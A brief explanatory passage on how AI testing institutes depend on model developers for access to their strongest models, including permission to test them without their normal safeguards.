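The testing institutes depend on companies more for access to models than for conclusions about them. They can test a downloadable model without permission, but the strongest models are usually available only through the company that made them. An institute also needs the company's permission to run such a model without its normal safeguards. If the company refused, the institute could still test the public version, but it might learn more about the safeguards than about what the model could do without them.
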